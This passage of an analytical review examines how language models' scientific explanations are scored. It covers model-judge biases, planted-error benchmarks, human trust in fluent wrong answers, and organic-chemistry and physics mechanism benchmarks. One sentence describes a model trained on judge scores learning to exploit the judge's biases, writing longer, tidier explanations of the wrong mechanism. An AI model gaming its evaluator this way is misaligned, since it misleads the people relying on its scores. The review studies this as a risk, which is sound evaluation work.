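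The benchmark has serious limits as evidence. The tasks are private because they are users' own material, so nobody outside the company can run a new model on them. The company also designed the rubric and has an interest in the result. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents a later system from the company whose design specifically targets overclaiming. K-Dense's *Introducing K-Bench 01* announces that only one model clears the company's bar for acceptable work, an overall score of 8. The paper is more careful, and reports that two of the judges pass two models while the third passes none. No human scored any of the 1,602 runs or attempted any of the tasks, so nobody knows how well a working scientist would have done or whether one would have set the bar for acceptable work where the three judges did.

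## Whether readers and model judges notice a wrong explanation

Any score for an open-ended answer depends on whether the grader notices its errors. The carbocation account of bromobutane gets a low mark for mechanism only if the grader knows that the carbocation doesn't form. A grader who doesn't know this can judge the account only by its prose, which is good.

### How good writing raises a score

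People tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Psychologists attribute this to processing fluency, in which a sentence that takes little effort to read feels familiar, and familiar claims feel true. Judging people's explanations this way is reasonable when writing clearly requires understanding, as a student who can write a clear paragraph about nucleophiles has usually learned some chemistry. It is less reliable for language models, which can describe a reaction that doesn't occur as clearly as one that does.

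Model judges, the language models that score other models' output, have measurable biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale where zero means no preference, two Google models scored +0.76 and +0.72 in favour of markdown, a Claude model +0.68, a Llama model +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs had a weaker preference for markdown than four of the five judges, choosing it 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those judges.

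The order of the answers hardly mattered in those tests, but swapping it changed almost a quarter of the verdicts in the battery benchmark. Both results can be true, because random variation in a judge's verdicts can change many of them without favouring either position.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes model judges that give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Wu and Aji found that judges prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justify the choice by praising the style.

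Model judges also tend to favour their own output. This bias is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge's own answer may simply be better. Comparing the judge's marks with those of unrelated judges, as Brueckner and colleagues did, solves part of this problem.

These biases matter most when developers train models on judges' scores. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model can then learn to exploit a judge's bias instead of giving better answers. A model that did this when explaining science would write longer, tidier explanations that still described the wrong mechanism.

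### Finding a planted error

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot an error when the quality of the writing offers no clue. They took well-rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit, and had an open model, Gemma 2 27B, corrupt them by either reversing a claim or replacing a key term. One original answer mentioned the small chance that a cell miscopies its DNA. Gemma changed this to no chance in one corrupted version and changed DNA to RNA in another.

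Human annotators kept a corrupted answer only if it was coherent, contradicted the scientific consensus, and had the error's location marked correctly. A little over half of the answers passed. The finished benchmark has 1,001 question-answer pairs in ten scientific fields, 527 with a reversed claim and 474 with a swapped term. Wang and colleagues call the false answers "confabulations", meaning fluent and plausible text that is wrong.

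A model faces three tasks:

- **Detect** the error, either by judging one answer on its own or by picking the false answer from a pair.
- **Locate** it. A location counts as right if the passage the model marks and the true passage overlap by at least half of the text they cover between them.
- **Correct** a swapped term whose position is given, by restoring the original wording exactly. Wang and colleagues left reversed claims out of this task because models found them trivial to put right.

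The table shows each model's accuracy. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Detect, one answer | Detect, pair | Locate reversed claim | Locate swapped term | Correct term | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
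| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

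Guessing would score 0.50 on either detection task, so even the better models detect errors unreliably. GPT-4o, the best overall, found the swapped term less than half the time. Some models also did well at detection without locating the error. Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4o on single answers but located only 13% of swapped terms, so its correct "false" verdicts may have little to do with the actual errors.

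The results for pairs are surprisingly low. A model could judge the two answers separately, pick the one it calls false, and choose at random when it gives both the same verdict. On average, this would score about as well as its judgements of single answers. GPT-4o would get roughly 0.67 this way, but it scored 0.60 when it saw both answers together, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.67 to chance. This matters for model judges because many evaluations ask them to compare two answers side by side.

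Wang and colleagues also conclude that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but their results support this only in a narrow sense. Average accuracy roughly doubled from the smallest to the largest model in both the Gemma and Llama families, but one type of mistake persisted. When a model marked the wrong passage, that passage usually had nothing to do with the error, and was often a prominent technical term or a scientific-sounding phrase. The share of such mistakes was 67% at 1B and 61% at 70B.

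However, that comparison sets a small Gemma model against a large Llama model. Within the Gemma family, the share of mistakes that were wild misses fell from 67% at 1B to 52% at 27B, but within the Llama family it fell only from 64% to 61%. This share also doesn't measure how many mistakes a model made. A fairer conclusion is that larger models made fewer mistakes, but more than half of those mistakes were still wild misses. Asking for a chain of thought did not help either. With worked examples and a chain of thought, Gemma 3 27B's detection score fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

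The benchmark is limited evidence about today's judges. Annotators agreed only 73% of the time on which corrupted answers were valid, so some of the answer key may be debatable. The newest models in the table, the Gemma 3 family, date from early 2025. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar task to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1. Each of its 713 test cases pairs a peer-reviewed paper with an inserted error chosen to invalidate one of the paper's key claims. Such an error is closer to a wrong mechanism than a single swapped word in a forum answer is.

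### Readers with a wrong answer in front of them

*Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about human readers. It introduced SCiPS-QA, a set of 742 hard yes-or-no science questions, some of them open problems with no known answer. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 65% of the questions correctly. Eight evaluators, two each for physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science, rated how convincing its reasoning was from 1 to 5. All had at least a graduate degree in their subject. Each subject had 30 passages, and one group of evaluators saw the model's final answer with the reasoning, while the other saw only the reasoning.

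Correct responses got higher ratings than incorrect ones, but a considerable fraction of the incorrect ones still scored above 3. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that the model deceived their evaluators. That conclusion goes a bit far, because the evaluators rated how convincing a passage was, not whether it was true, and an expert can find an argument convincing without believing it. "Incorrect" also refers only to the final answer, so some of these passages may have contained sound reasoning with an error at the end.

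Bajpai and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of whether seeing the answer helped evaluators. In the introduction, they say the deception was worse when evaluators saw the answer, but in the results, they say evaluators judged better with it. The model judges did worse than the people. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most incorrect passages full marks for factual accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, gave full marks to even more of them.

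In a more direct experiment, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge whether answers were right. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

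The study had five conditions with 25 people each. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: R1's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation giving arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct | Explanation rated helpful |
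|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | n/a |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The most worrying result is that participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown. Palod and colleagues also conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but the table supports this only weakly. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 percentage points.

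They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In their table, the summary also does both, though its effects are smaller. People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7.3 points below the group that saw nothing. But with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, and more if judgements by the same person are correlated. The idea is promising but needs a larger trial.

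Participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it afterwards. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged the answer right 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they did not, they judged it right only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Participants were therefore more likely to believe an answer when they found the trace helpful, but their judgements were not more accurate. Finding the trace helpful may not have caused the belief, since participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, and those who had accepted it may have rated its explanation more favourably.

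Palod and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Showing sources, which give readers something to check besides the prose, made people rely less on incorrect answers.

### Model judges against working scientists

The largest comparison of model judges with experts is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted the puzzle each one addressed. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses without seeing the preprint's own. The scientists who wrote each preprint received five of these to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of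 ratings.

Three model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, rated hypotheses on the same scale and with the same instructions as the scientists. Their correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any dimension, a level at which a judge's ratings account for about an eighth of the variation in the scientists'. The judges bunched their ratings in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes barely widened the spread. Other automated measures, such as unusual word combinations and distance from the source text, did about as well as chance at picking the more novel of two ideas.

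Later studies are more encouraging about judges. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts and several model judges scored 50 research proposals from nine AI systems. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the best three judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The paper treats these as comparable, but an average of two people is less noisy than either person alone and therefore easier to match. A third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the first two would be expected to correlate with their average at

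0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

The judges fall a little short of that, though with 50 proposals the difference could easily be chance.

In two other studies, model judges also agreed with people in most cases. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators in about 72% of cases on which of two proposals was more original, and SciJudge-30B agreed with them in 77% on likely impact. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge matched the majority verdict of five experts on eight out of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

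These results are much better than Bao and colleagues', probably in part because the judges are newer. The task may also have been easier, because proposals from nine systems are likely to vary more in quality than five hypotheses about one puzzle, and large differences are easier to see. Bao and colleagues also compared the judges with individual authors, who know the problem unusually well and have their own tastes.

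All of these studies concern research ideas and reports. A judge that agrees with experts about which proposal is more promising could still miss a wrongly proposed carbocation in an otherwise polished explanation. None of these experiments tested this by planting such an error.

### The steps that experts leave out

Some wrong explanations leave out a link in the reasoning but contain no false statement for a judge to catch. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grading the Unspoken*, looked for missing links in quantum field theory and string theory, where published arguments often skip steps that specialists find obvious. They wrote twelve questions and graded ten models' answers by expert annotation on five levels. The first four levels are for a correct final statement, naming the key concepts, a chain of reasoning that connects them, and the step that experts usually leave out. The fifth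 is a bonus for wider insight.

One question is why a symmetry can break spontaneously only in an infinite volume. A symmetry breaks spontaneously when a system with several equivalent lowest-energy states settles into one of them. An answer reaches the third level by explaining that in a finite volume, quantum tunnelling mixes these states into a single symmetric one. To reach the fourth level, it must also show that the tunnelling shrinks exponentially as the volume *V* grows, roughly as *e*^(−*cV*) for a constant *c*, and so disappears in the infinite limit. Without that step, the answer sounds complete but doesn't explain why the volume must be infinite.

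| Model | Statement correct | Reasoning chain present | Omitted step supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (non-thinking) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
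| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

A grader who checked only the final statement would see almost no difference between these models, while one who looked for the omitted step would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro far above Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strongest model nearly closed the gap, so language models don't inevitably fail this way. But with only twelve questions, each answer changes a model's score by about eight percentage points, and a breakdown elsewhere in the paper credits GPT-5.2 with one more omitted step than the main results do.

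For one question, Yu and colleagues tested two wordings of a hint about whether two statements used the word "anomaly" in the same sense. Qwen3.5 went from meeting none of the five levels to meeting four, and eight of the other nine models improved or held their score under both wordings. The researchers infer that the models had the knowledge but failed to identify which distinction to apply.

The experts did all the grading, so the study doesn't show how well a model judge would do. It does show that a judge would need a small reference mechanism, like the one Yu and colleagues made by writing down the omitted step for each question in advance. Without that note, a judge would have to notice that a step was missing, even though specialists rarely write that step down.

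### Expert criteria and trained judges

One response is to give the judge a checklist of what experts look for. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) created such lists for seven tasks, including classifying supernovae and predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A research agent drafted the lists and ten experts corrected them. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 raises the risk.

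GPT-5-mini then does the scoring. It splits an explanation into single claims, sets aside those that are irrelevant or lack support in the data, and groups the rest under the criteria they relate to. Each group earns 1 if it fully reflects the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim takes the best mark of any group it belongs to, claims set aside earlier get 0, and the final score is the average:

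score = (1/*n*) × (sum of the best marks of all *n* claims)

Padding lowers this average, so the method should be less prone to the bias towards length. But the average does not account for completeness. An explanation consisting only of "the patient is at risk because she is 72" could score a perfect 1.0, and adding a true but vague remark about her temperature would lower the score.

Havaldar and colleagues checked 211 of the judge's marks by hand and scored its accuracy at 0.923, counting borderline marks as half right. The checkers were co-authors with doctoral training in machine learning, not the experts. Their agreement with each other was only 0.405 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. More importantly, Havaldar and colleagues did not compare their method with a judge that had no criteria, so nobody knows whether the criteria improve agreement,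 or by how much.

The experts' comments show that the judge can still overrate an explanation. It gave full marks to a claim that fading across all wavelengths supported a diagnosis of a type Ia supernova, a kind of exploding star. An astrophysicist would give it only partial credit, since many short-lived objects fade like that. The claim is true and uses an expert's criterion, but it can't distinguish a type Ia supernova from the alternatives. In the January 2026 tests of six models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, expert alignment scores also had little relation to whether the predictions were right.

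Another response is to let the judge look things up. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports over 13% higher agreement with experts for a novelty checker that retrieved related papers.

Training a judge on expert ratings has produced a clearer gain. Bao and colleagues turned each scientist's ratings into pairs of ideas and trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to give every idea a score *r* so that

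P(scientist rates A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

with an additional term that takes account of how far apart the two ratings were. They then tested it on pairs it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
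| Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing preference model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The biology judge averages 66%, against 52% for the existing preference model. o4-mini's results below 50% are probably due to it often giving two ideas nearly the same rating, which leaves no clear winner. Bao and colleagues also note that the trained judges score above 61%, the rate at which human reviewers agree with each other. That rate comes from reviews of conference papers, a different task, so the comparison is only rough.

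It is also unclear what the trained judge has learned. Scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as more probable, and a judge trained on those ratings will presumably pick up the same preference. That preference may be partly justified, because someone who has just finished a study has good reason to favour its hypothesis. But nobody ran experiments to test which of the AI's hypotheses were true, so even a judge that always agreed with the scientists would only be matching their sense of what is plausible.

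## Checking each step against a known mechanism

When chemists already know how a reaction works, a grader can compare each step of a model's explanation with the reference mechanism instead of judging whether the explanation seems plausible. A program can do most of the comparison. This kind of testing is done mainly in organic chemistry because the field has a precise notation for mechanisms and its textbooks contain many answers.

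The notation breaks a mechanism into *elementary steps*, each a single event in which bonds form or break. An *intermediate* is a molecule or ion that one step produces and a later step uses up. Chemists can write each structure in SMILES, a line of text that both language models and ordinary programs can read. 1-Butanol, for instance, is CCCCO, with the hydrogen atoms left out.

### What a program can check without an answer key

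A program can catch some mistakes before comparing anything with a reference. RDKit, a widely used chemistry toolkit, reads each SMILES string and rejects impossible structures, such as a neutral carbon with five bonds.

A program can also check that no atoms, electrons or charge appear or vanish. Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, give an example in which acid turns a ketone carrying an azide group (three nitrogen atoms in a row) into a ring compound. Their record counts the outer electrons at each step:

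| Step | Outer electrons before | Outer electrons after | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ketone's oxygen picks up a proton | 84 | 84 | +1 |
| The azide attacks the ketone's carbon and closes a ring | 84 | 84 | +1 |
| Nitrogen gas leaves and the ring rearranges | 84 | 74 + 10 | +1 |
| The proton leaves | 74 | 74 | +1 |

An answer that forgot the nitrogen gas would be two atoms and ten electrons short at the third step.

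The last kind of check needs *atom mapping*, which gives each atom a number that it keeps throughout the reaction. Without the numbers, a program can detect that a carbon chain has changed shape but not which carbon moved.

All of these checks test whether a step follows the formal rules for writing chemistry. The carbocation account of bromobutane passes every one, because a carbocation has a valid structure and the atoms and charges balance. A valid structure is therefore better evidence of fluency than of mechanistic fidelity, and distinguishing the two requires a reference mechanism.

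### Marking one step at a time

*oMeBench* reports over 10,000 annotated steps, but its test set has only 858, in 196 reactions from textbooks and databases. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reactions, and experts corrected 189 of them. Four annotators, all prizewinners in chemistry competitions, then labelled each step with one of 30 subtypes, such as "nucleophilic addition". Two of them worked independently on each reaction, and a third settled disagreements.

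Most of the 10,000 steps are in a training set. The developers turned 167 reactions into templates, asked Gemini for different side groups to attach, and used a program to discard invalid structures. The resulting reactions are chemically plausible, but chemists have not necessarily observed them.

In the test, the model receives the reactants, the conditions and the product, so it gets no credit for predicting the outcome. It must supply the type of each step and the intermediate that follows. A program lines up these steps with the reference, using a method that biologists use to align DNA sequences, and calculates

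S = Σ w_k × T_k × I_k

where the sum runs over the reference steps. *T_k* is 1 if the model gets the type of step *k* right and 0 if not, *I_k* does the same for the intermediate, and the weights *w_k* add up to 1. A more lenient version replaces *I_k* with a measure of structural similarity, which counts only if it is at least 0.6.

Suppose the reference has four steps and a model matches three. The model scores 0.75 if the steps are weighted equally, but 0 under exact match, which requires the whole mechanism.

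*oMeBench* gives the steps of a reaction different weights, which can greatly affect a model's score. One of its four-step reactions is the Nazarov cyclisation, in which acid makes an open-chain ketone close into a five-membered ring. The first proton transfer has a weight of 0.10, the ring closure 0.57, the loss of a proton 0.24 and the final proton transfer 0.08. A model that misses only the last step scores 0.92, while one that misses only the ring closure scores 0.43. This seems sensible because the ring closure is the central step, but it makes the score depend on the experts' judgement of each step's importance.

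A model could also insert an impossible step between two correct ones and still get full marks. Each extra step carries a penalty of one millionth, which helps the program choose between alignments but isn't included in the score. The developers wanted to tolerate harmless additions, such as a proton attaching and then leaving, but the program doesn't distinguish these from impossible steps.

A 2026 update gives these scores out of 100:

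| Model | Valid structures | Step types right | Score *S* | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 66.6 | 42.6 | 59.6 | 41.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.0 | 61.6 | 41.4 | 60.7 | 39.6 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 57.8 | 34.9 | 56.5 | 32.4 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2 | 53.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 11.1 |
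| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.8 | 51.5 | 25.4 | 39.4 | 23.8 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 51.9 | 23.6 | 42.5 | 21.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 14.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The two leading models show the gap between fluency and fidelity in chemical notation. They write valid structures almost every time but earn less than half the credit for the mechanism. The gap is closing. Mechanism scores rose from 3.9 for GPT-4o to 23.6 for GPT-5 and 42.6 for GPT-5.5, while validity rose only from 83.7 to 99.2. Because mechanism scores are rising so quickly, the table may already understate what the best models can do.

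ChemDFM-8B, the chemistry model that topped the battery benchmark's disputed ranking, scored zero. RDKit could read almost none of the structures it wrote, so the score reflects the model's notation more than its grasp of chemistry.

Scores also fall as mechanisms get longer. Models often reproduce mechanisms of two or three steps, but beyond five they frequently leave out intermediates or rearrangements. Skipped steps made up 20.8% of the errors that the developers recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the score is an average over steps, long and short mechanisms would have the same expected score if every step were equally hard. Either long mechanisms contain harder steps, or an early mistake leads to errors in later steps. Both are probably true, since models do worst on rearrangements, radical reactions and ring closures such as the Nazarov cyclization.

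The developers also put three similar reactions from the training set, with their mechanisms, into the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 47.6 to 69.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 25.4 to 55.1. Randomly chosen reactions barely helped the models tested with them. The models may have been adapting an answer they could see, which is a simpler explanation than that they knew the chemistry and only needed a reminder. The developers describe the training templates as abstractions of the test reactions, so a similar reaction will often have the same mechanism with different side groups. Their overlap check rules out nearly identical molecules but not shared mechanisms. Qwen3-4B similarly seems to have copied the pathways that Kim and colleagues put in its prompt.

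### All or nothing

Dang and colleagues' FukuyamaBench, from July 2026, is harder and is scored by exact match. It contains 319 problems and 1,997 steps from a Japanese workbook on reaction mechanisms. Set A has 78 basic problems, Set B has 131 at about graduate level, and Set C has 110 from research laboratories. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed the workbook's drawings, parsing 63 of the 78 problems in Set A correctly but only 34 of the 110 in Set C. Chemists then corrected its output.

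In the main task, a model receives the starting materials and conditions and must predict both the intermediates and the product. Chemists often skip obvious steps when writing out a mechanism, so Dang and colleagues compare answers at checkpoints instead of at every elementary step. A checkpoint marks a change in the bonds between atoms other than hydrogen, or a change from one type of compound to another. Consecutive proton transfers share a checkpoint.

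Models answer each problem several times. If *c* of *n* answers match the reference, the chance that a random selection of *k* answers includes at least one match is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With one match in eight answers, for example, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@8 is 1.

Dang and colleagues used the benchmark to test a training method. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on 3,650 mechanisms with written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 reactions, rewarding the model for each correct step. FlowER, the specialised model in the table, is a smaller system that predicts elementary steps by tracking electrons.

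| Model | Set A, one try | Set A, eight tries | Set B, one try | Set C, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.3% | 39.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0% | 19.2% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9.8% | 20.5% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B after training | 8.3% | 15.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B before training | 6.9% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| FlowER | 5.1% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

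The headline result is a rise from 6.9% to 8.3% on Set A, or about one problem in 78. Training made the model slightly worse on Sets B and C. Across all 319 problems, the trained model solves about 3.2% on the first try and the base model about 3.6%, but with eight tries the trained model leads by roughly 5.3% to 4.4%. These results don't support the claim that training improved the model's grasp of mechanisms in general.

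Other tasks show a clearer benefit. When models also receive the final product and only have to fill in the intermediates, the trained model finds 10.3% of the pathways in Set A and the base model 1.3%. When they receive a correct intermediate and must predict the next one, the trained model is right 8.9% of the time and the base model 1.7%. But both base model scores are hard to reconcile with the 6.9% of whole pathways it completes without the final product, because having more information should help and predicting a single step should be easier. The tasks probably differ in prompting or scoring in ways that affect the comparison.

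Exact match is a severe test because one wrong step makes the whole pathway wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro predicts the next step correctly 49.8% of the time on Set A. If the steps were independent, it would complete a three-step pathway about 12% of the time (0.498³ ≈ 0.12). On Set C, it gets 32.7% of next steps right but 1.0% of pathways.

After the first stage of training, the model matched 59% of checkpoints but had fewer exact matches than the base model because it kept adding steps. A researcher who saw only the exact-match score would conclude that the training had made the model worse at chemistry, when it had mostly made its answers too long.

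### Valid alternatives and invalid reasons

A reaction may have more than one defensible mechanism, but exact match accepts only one and will mark a reasonable alternative as wrong. Chemists sometimes disagree about the order of two steps, or revise a textbook mechanism after new measurements.

Dang and colleagues concede that their scoring may give too little credit to plausible alternatives. Their checkpoints help when two chemists would describe the same route in more or less detail, but not when the routes differ. Scoring eight tries and requiring only one match helps if the model varies its answer, but not if it gives the same valid alternative every time. *oMeBench* gives partial credit, so a valid alternative loses credit only for the steps where the routes diverge. Chemists could check for the problem more directly by reading a sample of the rejected pathways and counting how many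 are valid.

One of Dang and colleagues' examples shows why that count would be useful. The Hofmann rearrangement turns an amide into an amine with one carbon fewer, through an isocyanate intermediate. GPT-5 had broadly the right idea, but its structures did not match the checkpoints. It lost some of the credit over bookkeeping, because it wrote out spectator molecules such as water and chloride at each stage.

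The trained model's answer to the same problem has the opposite and more serious weakness. Dang and colleagues present it as a success because its structures match the checkpoints, but its explanation is wrong in two places. First, the model writes that the amide's nitrogen attacks the oxygen of hypochlorite and expels chloride, forming a nitrogen–chlorine bond. Expelling the chloride can't form that bond, and the nitrogen actually attacks the chlorine. Second, the model explains the formation of the isocyanate by a rearrangement of electrons around the nitrogen. It never mentions that a ring of carbon atoms moves from a carbon to the nitrogen, which is what makes the reaction a rearrangement. In the model's own atom mapping, ring atom 6 is attached to carbon 7 before the step and to nitrogen 8 after it.

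The program compared only the structures, which matched, and did not check the prose. A mechanism can therefore get full marks at every step while the accompanying explanation gives the wrong cause for one of them. This is the right-outcome, wrong-mechanism cell at the level of single steps, with each intermediate as the outcome. oMeBench also requires the type of each step, which catches some of these errors but not all, because a model can label a step correctly and still misdescribe it.

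### Choosing the next step

Many errors in these benchmarks come from writing structures, which is a different skill from judging chemistry. In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) removed the need for models to write structures. Their program breaks mechanisms into two kinds of move. In an ionisation, a bond weakens by one order (from double to single, or from single to none) and leaves charges on its atoms. In an attack, an atom with a spare pair of electrons forms a bond to an atom with room for them.

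At each step in a mechanism, the program offers the true next move and five others that its rules allow. The language model receives the reaction and the correct moves so far, and scores each option separately from 0 to 10. It succeeds if the true move scores higher than all five others. Random choice would succeed 17% of the time.

| Model | Average over 12 reactions | Best reaction | Worst reaction |
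|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 95% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 80% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 70% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 70% | 5% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o, which scored almost zero when it had to write mechanisms for oMeBench, did much better than chance here. Some of the difference is very likely because recognition is easier than writing, but we can't attribute all of it to that because the reactions and tasks also differ.

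The wrong options obey the same rules as the right one, so a model can't succeed just by producing valid chemistry. But the test's difficulty depends on the wrong options, because a move can be legal under such simple rules and still look absurd to any chemist. The model also starts each choice from a correct history, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later choices. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that their moves can't express whether two changes happen together or in sequence, so the test can't distinguish SN1 from SN2.

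### Known mechanisms in physics

Outside organic chemistry, researchers can get a reference mechanism by building it into a simulation. *PhysFieldBench* (Ma, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does this for physical fields, quantities such as temperature or air speed that vary across space and time. The benchmark has 1,160 multiple-choice questions about images of fields. In 210 of them, a model must identify the process or pair of processes that mainly drives what the image shows. The correct answer comes from the equation that generated the field.

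Some questions have four options and others five or six, so Ma and colleagues rescale accuracy *a* by the rate *r* expected from guessing:

score = 100 × (a − r) / (1 − r)

GPT-5.5 had the highest mechanism score of the 12 models, 48.1, which corresponds to about 57% accuracy on a six-option question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.5. A small image model trained separately on each task scored 63.6, so the images contain usable evidence that the language models fail to use. The comparison is uneven because the language models had no training on the tasks.

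In one example, Gemini 3 Flash was asked to explain a two-dimensional field that faded and became smoother. It described both changes correctly but attributed them to diffusion, which spreads a quantity out. Its explanation also included linear advection, which carries a pattern along without changing its shape, on the grounds that there was no steepening. The true processes were reaction, which here creates or removes the quantity in place, and nonlinear advection, in which a pattern's speed depends on its height.

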